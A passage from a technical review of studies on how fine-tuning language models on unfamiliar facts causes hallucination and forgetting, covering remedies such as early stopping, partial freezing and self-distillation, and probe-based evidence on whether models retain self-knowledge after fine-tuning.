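Here |*D*| is the size of the training set, and the two *N*s are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model can reproduce. Learning an unknown example lowers accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raises it. When half the training examples are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% for a model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% for one that has learned everything. The measured accuracies were somewhat higher, but they also fell by 4.2 points.

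The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. That alone doesn't establish a cause, because longer training also increases the number of unknown examples learned. The comparison between training with and without the unknown examples is stronger evidence, because the number of passes stays the same.

The damage is easiest to see in models trained on a single category. The table gives accuracy in percent, first at the best stopping point and then after 50 passes.

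| Training examples | HighlyKnown test questions | MaybeKnown test questions | All test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 40.5 → 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown only | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 43.6 → 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 39.2 → 35.4 |
| Unknown only | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 37.5 → 25.8 |

After 50 training passes over only unknown facts, the model failed on almost half of the questions that the base model had answered correctly with every set of examples. Much of this loss doesn't show in the overall accuracies because a third of the test questions were ones the model could never answer.

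The model performed best when trained on MaybeKnown facts, which it recalled only some of the time, rather than on the facts it knew best. This training helped it recall other MaybeKnown facts. Developers who remove unknown facts from their training data, as in the methods that match answers to a model's knowledge, may therefore get better results if they keep the MaybeKnown ones.

Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that did not appear in training. For example, training on locations the model did not know could lower its accuracy on who founded a company. The losses reached 6 points on these seven kinds, compared with 14 points on the kinds used in training. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had learned to produce answers that had no basis in its knowledge, which fits the imitation argument. Later experiments with invented place names point to a different cause for at least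 some of the damage.

### Early stopping and "I don't know"

Stopping training when performance on the development questions peaks avoids most of the harm, because the model hasn't yet learned many of the unknown facts. This is straightforward when all the examples are short questions, but harder in ordinary instruction tuning, which mixes many tasks that may each have a different best stopping point.

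Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown training examples with "I don't know". In this test, half of the training examples were unknown. The table converts their results into shares of all test questions after 50 passes:

| Training answers for unknown examples | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

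Relabelling the examples cut wrong answers by about two thirds, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 4.4 percentage points. The model was right on 61.8% of the questions it chose to answer, both at the best stopping point and after 50 passes. It answered slightly fewer questions after 50 passes (55.6%, down from 58.7%), so the total number of right answers fell a little. But relabelling prevented most of the damage from training too long, presumably because the model no longer had thousands of new facts to memorise.

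These experiments covered only one model. Running 170 prompts for every question made it expensive to repeat them on others.

### Known facts with and without new ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three open base models and measured the damage more directly. They sorted EntityQuestions facts with the same method and kept only the HighlyKnown and Unknown ones. They trained each model on 8,000 facts of each kind, then tested it on HighlyKnown facts that were not in the training data. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so a loss of accuracy on these facts measures hallucination.

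Kaplan and colleagues got most of their results from Qwen2.5 1.5B. In the first one or two passes over the training data, the model learned to answer in the required format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93%. As it learned the unknown facts over the following passes, that accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78.0%. The fall levelled off once the model had learned nearly all of the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed stable and ended at 95.8%, so training for many passes did no comparable damage by itself.

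Larger models also lost accuracy, though somewhat less. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B ended at about 85% to 86%, which was 11 to 12 points below the same models trained only on known facts. Accuracy dropped more on facts the models knew less securely: on MaybeKnown facts, it fell from about 64% to 43% in the small Qwen model and by 18 to 19 points in the larger two.

Training only on known facts also lowered the small model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, from around 16% to about 5%, while ordinary SFT with unknown facts left it at about 14%. The researchers suggest that training on easily recalled facts might make barely accessible ones harder to retrieve. This is another reason not to restrict training data to the facts a model knows best.

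### Updating only part of the model

Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Earlier research found that both parts help recall facts, but linked storing them especially to the feed-forward parts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore froze some weights, leaving them unchanged, and trained the rest. The table shows the small Qwen model's accuracy after training.

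| Weights updated | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention parts only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Output matrices of the feed-forward parts | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Input matrices of the feed-forward parts | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| All feed-forward parts | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, no unknown facts in training | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

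The attention-only model learned the answer format without learning the new facts, and it kept the old ones. Freezing is therefore useful when a developer wants to teach a style or task and the new facts in the examples are incidental, but not when the developer wants the model to learn those facts. Across the table, accuracy on the held-out facts falls further as the model learns more new ones, whichever part of the network is trained.

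According to an appendix to the same study, updating all of the attention weights is not enough to prevent forgetting, and developers must restrict training to a single attention matrix. But in the table, the model with all attention weights updated kept slightly more old knowledge than any model with only one attention matrix updated.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts while limiting how much its answers change. It uses a frozen earlier copy of the model as a reference and adds a penalty whenever the new model's probabilities move away from the copy's:

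$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_v p_{\text{old}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token *v* and is zero when the two models agree. Training averages it over the tokens in the examples. The strength of the penalty is λ, which Kaplan and colleagues set to 1. They also sharpened both models' probabilities before comparing them, which gives more weight to the most probable tokens.

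On a new fact, the two parts of this loss conflict, because the SFT loss raises the probability of the new answer while the penalty favours the older copy's answer. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under standard SFT. Its accuracy on the held-out facts ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below the peak. A stronger penalty protected old facts better but slowed the learning of new ones.

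The researchers made the copy after one pass over known facts only, when the model had learned the format but no new facts. The untouched base model was a worse reference because it hadn't learned the format, and later copies were worse because they had already begun to forget old facts.

Methods that limit changes to the model's weights rather than to its answers, such as pulling the weights towards their earlier values or training small LoRA matrices, prevented much less forgetting. Accuracy on the held-out facts ended between 80.4% and 83.4%, only a few points above standard SFT.

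### Ordinary instruction data

Lists of isolated facts are unusual training data, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, whose answers mix facts with much other content. They then tested the model on 229 facts that it had recalled reliably before fine-tuning. They also measured how often a Llama model rated the Qwen model's answers above the reference answers on 200 instructions, counting a tie as half a win.

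| Model | Preferred answers | Accuracy on known facts | Change from the peak | Change from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% | – | – |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Attention parts only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points |

The larger fall, of 7.4 points, compares accuracy at the end of training with the highest accuracy in any of the three runs, the 86.9% that standard SFT reached after three passes. Standard SFT then lost 6.6 points in the fourth pass and 0.8 in the fifth. It ended only 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of about six of the 229 questions.

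If standard SFT had stopped after three passes, it would have had better recall than either remedy had at the end. The result supports early stopping as much as it supports self-distillation. It also gives little reason to think that brief instruction tuning on data like Alpaca's causes severe forgetting. The scores for preferred answers varied by a point or two between repeated tests of the same base model, so self-distillation's small advantage over standard SFT on that measure may be noise.

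### Three possible causes

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting and worked out what each would predict:

- Imitation: the model learns to answer whether or not it knows. They expected unknown facts to do similar damage whatever the new names looked like.
- Limited capacity: the model runs out of room, and new facts push out old ones. Damage should then spread widely and grow with the number of new facts, again whatever the names looked like.
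- Interference: changes that teach the model about one name also affect names that it represents in a similar way. Damage should then depend on how similar the new names are to the old ones.

To separate these, they invented places and taught the small Qwen model which country each was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both groups used the same kinds of questions and countries, and the number of new places ranged from a thousand to a million.

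The model learned all the invented facts in every case. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points from its peak. With a million random identifiers, it fell by about 4 points, and with fewer identifiers the loss was no larger. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random labels hardly changed these results, so the damage depended on the places' names, not on the answers.

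The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to measure how close the base model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Each model then learned 10,000 places.

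| New names | Average similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting rose at every step. This is good evidence for interference, because the researchers measured the similarity before training and kept the number of new facts the same each time. Limited capacity is a poor explanation, since the model could learn a million facts about random identifiers with little loss.

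Changes inside the model fit this explanation. Its representations of the held-out places shifted by about 5% during the first pass, whatever the new names were. The shift then grew to about 11% with name-like places, but stayed near 5% with random identifiers or with self-distillation on name-like places.

Kaplan and colleagues give good reason to doubt that imitation caused the model's errors on facts it had once known, but their results are compatible with imitation causing other fabrications. They tested the model only on such facts, so its accuracy can't show whether it also became more likely to guess about places it had never known. The imitation argument is mainly about such guesses. Kang and colleagues' models, for example, imitated the training answers mainly on unfamiliar questions.

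Freezing a model's feed-forward parts or training it with self-distillation helps it keep more of its old facts, but it might still learn from the training examples to name a country confidently when asked about a place it doesn't know.

A model that gives a wrong answer about Milan may still have the fact stored. Kaplan and colleagues allow that interference may damage recall without erasing knowledge, since models often hold knowledge that they fail to state.

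### Why similar names interfere

A simple mathematical model of memory shows how learning about Bergadena could change an answer about Milan. Each place *x* has a key *k*_x, the list of numbers with which the network represents it. Each possible answer *y* has a direction *u*_y. The memory *W* stores every fact by combining the key of the place with the direction of its country *f*(*x*):

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

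The score *s*_y(*x*) measures how strongly the memory associates place *x* with answer *y*, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. If all keys had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other, looking up Milan would return exactly the direction for Italy. Real keys overlap, so looking up Milan also returns a little of what the memory stores about other places.

Now suppose SFT teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. A small increase in the score of any other country raises the SFT loss in proportion to that country's current probability *p*_y. For Greece, the slope is its probability minus 1, so a higher score lowers the loss. A training step of size η moves the memory against these slopes:

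$$\Delta W = \eta\,\Bigl(u_{\text{Greece}} - \sum_y p_y u_y\Bigr)\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}$$

To find the effect on Milan, multiply this change by Milan's key:

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\; u_y^{\top}\Bigl(u_{\text{Greece}} - \sum_{y'} p_{y'} u_{y'}\Bigr)\,\bigl(k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top} k_{\text{Milan}}\bigr)$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. It determines how much of the lesson about Bergadena carries over to Milan.

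Suppose the model initially gives Bergadena a 60% chance of being in Italy, 30% Spain and 10% Greece. Let the answer directions be perpendicular with length 1, and η be 1. If the overlap is 0.7, one training step toward Greece raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and lowers its score for Italy by 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Italy's lead over Greece shrinks by 1.05, so if that lead was 1, the model now places Milan in Greece. If the overlap is only 0.1, the lead shrinks by 0.15 and the model still places Milan in Italy.

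With many new facts, the effects on Milan partly cancel, because some push its answer towards Greece and others towards Spain or Japan. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the total squared overlap, *S*_h. Kaplan and colleagues derive an approximate chance of forgetting a fact *h*:

$$\Pr(\text{forget } h) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \bigl(k_j^{\top} k_h\bigr)^2$$

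*M* is the number of new facts, *d* is the length of the keys, *m*_h is the right answer's lead before fine-tuning, and *g* is a decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, their overlap with the old one and the size of the training steps, and decrease as the right answer's lead grows. This fits the greater losses on MaybeKnown facts.

The formula also helps explain why self-distillation works better than restricting the weights. Interference changes the scores of competing answers, and self-distillation penalises those changes. A limit on the size of weight changes applies regardless of which keys overlap. In another test, with 10,000 name-like places, the researchers applied the self-distillation penalty only to the 76 tokens that the older copy considered most probable. Forgetting was about 3 points. With 76 random tokens, it was about 10 points,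 the same as under standard SFT.

Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as qualitative, and its predictions don't always match the measured forgetting. A million random identifiers, with their measured average similarity of 0.45, would give an *S*_h of at least 202,500, while 10,000 name-like places can give at most 10,000. The formula would therefore predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused about 4 points of forgetting and the name-like places caused 10.3. One possible reason is that the representations of all places have something in common, which raises the similarity between any two of them without making the model confuse them. The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during training, although the researchers observed the representations moving.

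### New people in synthetic biographies

The damage can come much earlier if the training data contains no known facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people.

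Within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, the model's performance on the original people collapsed, when it had still learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when the fine-tuning data included more new people. Some knowledge of the original people survived, and mixing biographies of them into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

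Gekhman et al. and Kaplan et al. found the reverse order: accuracy on old facts first rose, then fell as the model learned new ones. Their main experiments mixed known facts with unknown ones, which may have protected the model's old knowledge early on. Their models had also learned from a wide range of text, and at first fine-tuning mainly taught them to answer short questions. The small biography model had already learned the format, so fine-tuning on new people had no such benefit.

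Zucchet and colleagues trace the early collapse partly to overconfidence that existed before fine-tuning. As the model learned facts about the people in its pre-training data, it also began to make confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen. It was less confident about these people than about the familiar ones, but still more confident than it should have been. Fine-tuning on new people then had to correct many of these predictions, and the corrections damaged the knowledge the model had already stored. A tendency to guess can therefore arise in pre-training, before the model sees any SFT examples.

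Further training on people from the original data did not cause the same harm. Fine-tuning a model on people it had seen only rarely raised its accuracy on them from around 50% to almost 70%, without a rapid loss of other knowledge. This matches what Gekhman and colleagues found for MaybeKnown facts.

To locate the damage, Zucchet and colleagues checked whether the model still attended to a person's name when predicting an attribute, and found that its attention patterns had barely changed. They then trained a tiny network without attention to match random keys with values. It forgot old pairs in much the same way when it learned new ones. They concluded that the main damage was in the feed-forward layers, which agrees with the freezing experiments on Qwen.

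### Which new facts do the most harm

A small number of new facts can do considerable damage if the training data contains no known facts of the same kind. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the facts for 2,000 of them through further pre-training. They then used half of these people for the known facts in fine-tuning and the other half for test questions. The unknown facts came from the remaining 1,000 people.

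When the training data covered all four kinds of fact but one kind came entirely from unknown people, accuracy on test questions of that kind fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other three kinds and on real questions from EntityQuestions. The drop was smaller for the other three kinds, probably because the training data still contained known examples of them.

Dang and colleagues then varied the share of facts of one kind that the model didn't know, from 5% to 100%. When the known facts of that kind stayed in the training data, accuracy declined slowly until unknown facts dominated, then dropped sharply. When the researchers removed the known facts, accuracy fell steeply even if the share of unknown facts was low. The total proportion of new facts is therefore a poor guide to the risk. Removing the known facts also gave the model less practice with that kind of question, which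 may account for some of the difference.

The harm spread mainly between tasks with similar wording. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model to reason about attributes, for example by naming the field to which a person's subject belongs. They compared training on unknown people with training on known people and tested the model on variants of the same task. Accuracy fell by 25.6% on the original task and by the following amounts on the variants:

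| Wording of the variant | Same meaning as the original | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 18.8% | 16.6% |
| Different | 6.7% | 5.9% |

Similar wording mattered far more than similar meaning. That could explain some of the unexpected spread that Gekhman and colleagues found, since short questions about different facts often share words.

However, shared wording isn't always enough to cause much damage, since the random identifiers appeared in exactly the same question as the real places and did little. In the biography experiments, every name combined an English first name with a Chinese surname, so the new people's names probably resembled the known ones. Wording may determine how far the damage spreads mainly when the names are similar.

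Dang and colleagues also found that training on unknown people reduced the model's attention to the person's name in a question, and that accuracy tended to fall with it. This conflicts with the stable attention patterns Zucchet and colleagues saw in their smaller model. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the freezing experiments, because changing the feed-forward parts of one layer can change where later layers attend. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention parts close to their original values, the damage was smaller on both questions of the affected kind and real questions. But attention to names in the real questions fell further, so lost attention can't be the whole explanation.

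Changing the order of the training data worked better. The researchers added some known facts to a training set of unknown ones and put all the known facts at the end. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in random order worked less well. Putting known facts last helped even when they made up only 5% of the data. It also helped with kinds of fact that the final examples did not cover, so the model was probably not just relearning particular kinds of answer.

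## Evidence that the model still knows but no longer says so

A fine-tuned model that invents an answer may still have an internal signal that it doesn't know. Shi and colleagues found such a signal in a model that had become less honest after SFT, and they restored much of its tendency to abstain by resetting a fifth of its weights. Other work shows that a model's internal representation of truth hardly changes during SFT. This evidence is limited because the probes mostly detect false premises or false statements rather than gaps in a particular model's knowledge.

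"Still knows" can mean that a model stores the right answer but fails to produce it, or that it lacks the answer but retains a signal that it doesn't know. Shi and colleagues' claim concerns the second meaning.

### Honesty after 60 training steps

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA. As the model learned the task, its honesty fell substantially on FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises. They then trained this model on examples that answered "I don't know" wherever it lacked the knowledge. Its honesty rebounded sharply after only 60 weight updates. They reasoned that a model that had lost its sense of what it knows could not have recovered so fast.

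To look for the signal directly, they trained probes on the model's activations. Each probe was a logistic regression, which computes

$$p(\text{unanswerable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* gives each of them a weight, and *b* is a constant. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a high AUROC at every layer.

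Shi and colleagues also applied probes trained on the original model to the fine-tuned one without retraining them. This is a stricter test than using retrained probes, which might pick up a new pattern created by fine-tuning. A transferred probe works only if the old pattern is still in roughly the same place. The transferred probes kept a high AUROC after both LoRA training and full fine-tuning. They concluded that SFT had damaged the model's self-expression but left its self-knowledge intact.

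### Resetting a fifth of the weights

If fine-tuning damages only the model's ability to express what it knows, a small repair might be enough. Shi and colleagues' method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, looks for the neurons (here, single rows of a weight matrix) that matter for honesty, resets them to their values before fine-tuning, and then adjusts them to work with the rest of the network.

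The method first estimates how much each neuron matters, using Fisher information. In practice this is the average squared slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's weights. A large value means that small changes to the neuron have a large effect on the model's answers. The method computes one score, *s*_hon, on 128 honesty examples and another, *s*_task, on 128 examples of the task. It ranks the neurons by

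$$r = s_{\text{hon}} \log \frac{s_{\text{hon}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

A neuron with an honesty score of 4 and a task score of 1 gets a priority of 5.5. If both scores are 4, the priority is zero, because restoring that neuron could harm task performance as much as it helps honesty.

The method treats the top half of the neurons in each weight matrix as candidates for restoration. It then measures how much fine-tuning changed the candidates, relative to their original size, and selects the 40% of matrices where they changed most. Restoring the candidates in those matrices returns about a fifth of the weights to their original values.

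The justification for using Fisher information assumes that fine-tuning makes small changes to the weights in random directions, with no direction favored. Real fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that reduce the task loss, so Fisher scores are only a rough guide to which neurons SFT damaged.

Restoring some neurons creates a mismatch, because the others still have their fine-tuned values. The last step corrects for this. For each task weight *k* that fine-tuning changed, it adds the following to the restored weights:

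$$c_k = \frac{w_k^{\text{SFT}} - w_k^{\text{orig}}}{[H^{-1}]_{kk}}\, H^{-1}_{:,k}$$

*H* describes how changes in pairs of weights jointly affect the layer's output on honesty questions. Suppose two weights receive inputs of equal size with a correlation of 0.9, and fine-tuning raised one of them, the task weight, by 0.5 and left the other unchanged. The formula keeps the task weight at its new value and lowers the other by 0.45, which cancels most of the change in their combined output.

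On the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, the repair compared well with three methods that retrain the model on "I don't know" examples. One of these, ORPO, combines SFT and preference training in a single loss. F1 and the refusal gap in the table are averages over five tests: the three parts of UnknownBench, Known-Unknown Questions and SelfAware.

| Repair | Examples | Minutes | F1 | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy |
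|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52.0% | 31.1 points | 30.65% |
| SFT on "I don't know" examples | 5,000 | 8.8 | 70.6% | 33.4 points | 27.05% |
| DPO | 5,000 | 42.8 | 71.5% | 37.4 points | 29.00% |
| ORPO | 9,000 | 31.0 | 70.3% | 39.9 points | 29.60% |
| Neuron restoration | 256 | 3.9 | 72.8% | 42.6 points | 30.30% |

For the model fine-tuned on MedMCQA, the repair raised the average F1 from 57.2% to 73.0% and the refusal gap from 34.6 to 46.2 points. The researchers report consistent improvements on other Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

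### The headline figure

In their abstract, Shi and colleagues say that the method "recovers 33.25% of the compromised honesty". This figure cannot be the share of the honesty lost in SFT that the method restored, because the original models would then have had F1 scores above 100%. If the 20.9-point gain on the HotpotQA model were a third of the loss, the loss would be 63 points and the original model's average F1 would be about 115%. The MedMCQA figures would put it at about 105%.

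The 33.25% figure looks much more like a relative gain over the damaged model than the share of the loss that was recovered. F1 rose by 40.1% of its damaged value on HotpotQA and by 27.6% on MedMCQA, an average of 33.9%. The 33.25% figure covers four fine-tuning datasets and five model families, which would explain the small difference. The refusal gaps alone would allow either reading, but the second would require the original model to have had average gaps of about 66 and 70 points.

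The main comparison shows that the repaired model scores higher than the damaged one. Because it includes no scores for the model before SFT, it doesn't show how much honesty SFT removed or how close the repair came to restoring it.

### How the repaired model behaves

A model that abstained on everything would average an F1 of about 63% on these five tests, well above the damaged model's 52.0%. The published F1 scores and refusal gaps, combined with each test's mix of questions, imply the following abstention rates for the HotpotQA model before and after repair:

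| Test | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Refusal gap | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA) | 50% → 89% | 26% → 71% | 23.3 → 17.6 points | 0.62 → 0.66 |
| Invented concepts | 24% → 82% | 10% → 46% | 13.8 → 35.8 points | 0.57 → 1.01 |
| Altered search queries | 20% → 79% | 3% → 41% | 17.1 → 38.0 points | 1.07 → 1.03 |
| Known-Unknown Questions | 54% → 92% | 4% → 30% | 50.1 → 62.0 points | 1.83 → 1.93 |
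| SelfAware | 56% → 93% | 5% → 33% | 51.1 → 59.8 points | 1.78 → 1.89 |

On average, the repaired model declines 87% of the unanswerable questions, up from 41%, but also 44% of the answerable ones, up from 10%. Some of those extra abstentions may be honest. Accuracy on HotpotQA barely fell, so the model rarely withholds answers it would have got right on that task. Still, it declines 71% of questions with sound premises, which a user would notice.

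The last column separates willingness to abstain from the ability to tell the questions apart. It uses a measure from signal detection theory,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(a) - \Phi^{-1}(b)$$

where *a* and *b* are the abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). If a model simply becomes quicker to abstain, both positions move together and *d*′ stays the same.

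In four of the five tests, *d*′ hardly changed. The repair mainly lowered the model's threshold for saying "I don't know", and it clearly improved discrimination only on invented concepts. This fits half of Shi and colleagues' account rather well, since the damaged model's choices already distinguished the questions about as well as the repaired model's did. But the repair did not enable the model to express the fine distinctions that the probes could detect. On FalseQA, probes separated false premises from sound ones with a high AUROC, while the repaired model separated them poorly.

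### What the repair can't establish

The repair copies weights from the original model and then fits the remaining differences to that model's behaviour on honesty questions. Copying the old weights back could have restored self-knowledge as well as self-expression, so a successful repair doesn't show whether SFT had destroyed both or only self-expression.

Nor do the chosen neurons seem to be the only place where honesty can be restored. Shi and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA repair with the same number of randomly chosen neurons, and with the compensation step left out:

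| Neurons restored | Compensation | F1 | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 52.0% | 31.1 points |
| Random | No | 54.2% | 23.0 points |
| Selected | No | 66.0% | 33.1 points |
| Random | Yes | 65.4% | 36.3 points |
| Selected | Yes | 72.8% | 42.6 points |

With compensation, random neurons produced nearly half of the improvement in the refusal gap, and exactly half on MedMCQA. Choosing the neurons carefully helps, but the results don't support the idea that SFT switches off a small, separate set of honesty neurons.

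Prompting would be a cleaner test because it adds nothing from the original weights. The researchers tried showing the damaged HotpotQA model a few example questions with suitably uncertain answers. Its average F1 fell to 25.6% and its refusal gap to 14.3 points, both far below its scores without any repair. If the model could still recognize questions it can't answer and had only stopped saying so, the examples might have been expected to help. The researchers blame instruction tuning, which can make models worse at learning from examples in a prompt. They may be right, and Kirichenko and colleagues did raise abstention in reasoning models with a system prompt.

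### Is fast recovery a sign of intact knowledge?

Even sixty updates may be enough for a model to learn a simple habit. Training on "I don't know" examples may have taught the damaged model to abstain more often in general, without using any remaining ability to distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

In Shi and colleagues' comparison of repair methods, training the HotpotQA model on 5,000 "I don't know" examples raised its FalseQA F1 from 56.5% to 68.6%. But the gap between its refusal rates on false-premise and sound questions fell from 23.3 to 20.9 points. These scores imply that the model declined 86% of the false-premise questions and 65% of the sound ones after training. On this test, where the researchers saw honesty recover quickly, the training seems mostly to have increased refusals of both kinds of question.

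A good control would give the same 60 updates to a model that had never learned to abstain, such as a base model fine-tuned only on HotpotQA. If that model caught up just as fast, the speed would not be evidence that the ability had survived. A second control would keep the number of "I don't know" answers the same but assign them to questions at random, as Kang and colleagues did with TriviaQA. If abstention returned just as quickly, it would be a new habit. Shi and colleagues' main experiments include neither control.

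### What the probes may be reading

The probe results have a similar problem. A probe could separate FalseQA's false premises from its true ones by detecting an odd combination of words, such as "sun" and "eyes", rather than anything about what this particular model knows. SFT on HotpotQA would be unlikely to disturb such a signal, so the transferred probe would keep working whether or not the model still recognised the gaps in its own knowledge.

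Three changes would make the test more informative. First, researchers could use identically worded questions that all have answers, and sort them by whether the original model could recall each answer. A probe would then have to distinguish a question about a famous novelist's birth year from one about an obscure novelist's. Second, because the question itself partly reveals how famous the novelist is, a comparison probe should read the activations of a different model. If that probe predicts the first model's errors just as well, the signal comes from the question rather than from self-knowledge. Third, researchers could push the fine-tuned model's activations along the first probe's direction and see whether the model starts abstaining on the questions it can't answer. This would show that the model can use the information, whereas a probe shows only that the information is present.

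Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, included some of the controls that are missing from Shi and colleagues' main experiments. They trained probes to distinguish factual answers from hallucinated ones in three datasets: TruthfulQA and two collections of dialogues. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored an AUROC of 0.500, so the real probes weren't just memorising their training data. Answer length alone scored between 0.511 and 0.610. With the best layer for each dataset, their results for base and instruct models were almost identical:

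| Model | Average AUROC, base | Average AUROC, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.951 | 0.959 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.952 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.954 | 0.954 |

Post-training as a whole did not weaken this signal. Lee and colleagues say that instruction tuning sharpens it, based on a rise of 0.008 for Llama, but the Qwen averages don't change. They trained a separate probe for each model, so the comparison shows that the information is available before and after post-training, though perhaps not in the same form.

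Their probes also read answers that came with the dataset. When Lee and colleagues tested answers that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had written itself, the direction that had separated the supplied answers scored 0.477, no better than chance. The directions for the two kinds of answer were almost perpendicular. The pilot was small, with 817 answers from one model, but it tested the model's own answers, which are the ones that matter for honesty. A model can represent that a sentence it reads is false without doing the same for a sentence it is about to write.

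The signal also varies between datasets. The directions for two halves of TruthfulQA had a cosine similarity of about 0.85, but the average between different datasets was only about 0.12. Lee and colleagues think that different kinds of hallucination leave different traces. If so, finding that a probe still works on false premises after SFT doesn't show that the signal for an unknown birth date has survived too.

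Some hallucinations may also leave little trace of uncertainty. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. Some false answers come from misleading associations that the model learned in pre-training. The model draws on these associations much as it recalls facts, so a probe for missing knowledge might not flag the resulting answers.

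### Truth directions before and after SFT

Du and colleagues tested a nearby question with checkpoints that isolate SFT. They compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the Tülu 3 checkpoint made from it by SFT alone, and Meta's instruct model. Each model read simple statements, such as one placing a city in a country, and judged them true or false. At one layer, the researchers computed

$$t = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{true}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{false}}} h(x)$$

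which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. This truth direction was very similar in all three models.

The base model's direction also worked on the SFT and instruct models. On statements about cities, a probe built from the SFT model's own direction classified 84.5% correctly, and one built from the base model's direction classified 85.3%. Across six sets of statements, switching to the base model's direction changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +2.2 percentage points on the SFT model, and by between −2.3 and +3.8 points on the instruct model.

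Du and colleagues then used the direction to change the models' answers. They added it to the activations for a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one, and measured how far the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved towards the opposite extreme. With the base model's direction, the SFT model's preferences moved by 66% to 92% of the largest possible amount, within 2 percentage points of the result with its own direction. The SFT model therefore still uses the direction when it judges statements, which shows more than a correlation between the direction and truth.

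Stored facts also seem to stay usable after post-training. The researchers copied activations that encoded a fact from the base model into the post-trained models, and the post-trained models could almost always use them. Copying activations from the post-trained models into the base model often failed. Post-training appears to keep the old representations of facts while adding new ones that the base model can't use.

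This is good evidence that SFT doesn't disrupt a model's ability to distinguish true statements from false ones, at least for simple facts. It is weaker evidence about whether the model can detect when it doesn't know something, because the model only had to judge statements it was given. A model might correctly reject "The city of Seattle is in France" and still fail to detect that it is about to invent the location of a village.

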